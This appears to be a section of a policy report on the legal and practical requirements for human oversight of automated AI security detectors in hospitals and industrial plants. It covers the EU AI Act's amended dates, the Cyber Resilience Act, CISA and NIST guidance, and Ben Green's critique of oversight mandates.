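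### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Article 14 will apply to high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as first planned, and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

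A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a pump model before August 2028 can also keep selling new units without meeting the oversight rules until it significantly changes the AI system's design. Hospitals could therefore be using exempt models long after the rules take effect. Manufacturers would have to work out whether retraining a detector counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

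The duty may also differ between products. For factory machinery, the European Union moved the requirements out of the AI Act, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into machinery law by August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission can limit requirements such as Article 14 where product law already gives at least equal protection.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

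The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products. These requirements affect automated defence but don't specify who must approve a block. Under the Act as adopted, the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The clearest rule on automated action is that manufacturers must switch on automatic security updates by default where these are suitable for the product, but let users opt out or postpone them. A hospital could delay a camera's update until a technician is on site. Products must also protect their essential functions during and after an attack, and limit the harm they do to other devices and networks. A manufacturer might meet these requirements with automatic blocking, but a block that disabled the camera's essential functions could itself be a problem.

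The Act also requires products to record relevant security activity, although users can turn this off. This could help reviewers more than the update rule does, because an analyst who gets an alert about a new camera may have a log to check. Medical devices are exempt, so the requirement does not apply to the infusion pump.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter assessment, involving an outside body, for certain products, including intrusion detection systems. The assessment covers the product's own security, not whether analysts notice its detection errors. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, but it doesn't satisfy the human oversight duty in Article 14.

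### Official advice for industrial systems

Agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, have published more practical advice for industrial plants. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and covers AI in industrial systems generally, including its use to predict when a generator will fail.

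The agencies advise operators to limit active control of OT by AI "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays. This clearly covers a detector that closes a valve. It is less clear whether it covers a gateway that drops a camera's traffic, since blocking a connection doesn't directly control a physical process but may still interrupt one. The agencies are firmer about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments. They also want any process that uses AI to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation.

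The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook safety information that the AI misses and may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. False alarms can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. In a sample assessment of a maintenance system, the agencies therefore require false alarms to be rare and to come with context.

CISA and its partners recommend that operators ask for AI outputs that clearly document how the system reached its decision. They also suggest training staff to check those outputs against other sources, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. These checks are more useful than the documentation for catching mistakes, because independent evidence can show that a decision is wrong.

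The agencies refer readers to another voluntary document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which focuses on securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and countering attacks that use AI.

### Can a duty to supervise make matters worse?

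Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they asked people to do things they mostly can't do, according to the evidence, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person is supposedly in charge, and when the system fails, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

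Similarly, if a detector in a hospital wrongly isolated a pump, the vendor could blame the analyst for not pressing the override button, even if the analyst had only seconds to decide and no way of knowing that a patient was attached to the pump.

The evidence on analysts only partly supports Green's argument. In Bono's trial, analysts rejected about half of the planted mistakes, so their oversight was poor but not useless. Green also wrote about government decisions, where an agency can often manage without an algorithm. No person can block a 40-second flood by hand, so giving up automation would leave such floods unblocked. For floods, Green's argument is a good reason not to claim that a reviewer makes automatic blocking safe, but a weaker reason not to block automatically.

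One reply is that regulators can make oversight duties testable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists with experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the pump detector has a stop button and that staff have been trained on automation bias. An experiment could plant wrong verdicts and measure how often staff reverse them, but it costs more, and the result may not apply to another hospital or a later version of the detector.

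This reply agrees with much of Green's case. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adoption. The remaining disagreement is about what happens if the oversight fails its test. If the vendor can respond by adding another warning to the screen, the test may legitimise the system much as the untested duty did. The test is a safeguard only if failing it can stop the hospital from using automatic isolation.

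Among these texts, the AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence. Providers must test high-risk systems for compliance with its requirements and show in their technical documentation that the systems comply, including with Article 14. But that article requires that supervisors be "enabled" to oversee the system, so a provider could argue that working controls and clear instructions are enough. The 2026 amendments allow makers of many regulated products to test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale, where they could measure how staff handle wrong verdicts.

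NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations assess their oversight. CISA and its partners recommend tests when a plant integrates an AI system, but these concern the machine more than the operator, covering matters such as delays, compatibility and the model's accuracy. None of these texts sets a minimum share of wrong verdicts that supervisors must catch. The European standards still in development could specify how to measure that share, even if they leave each sector to set the minimum.
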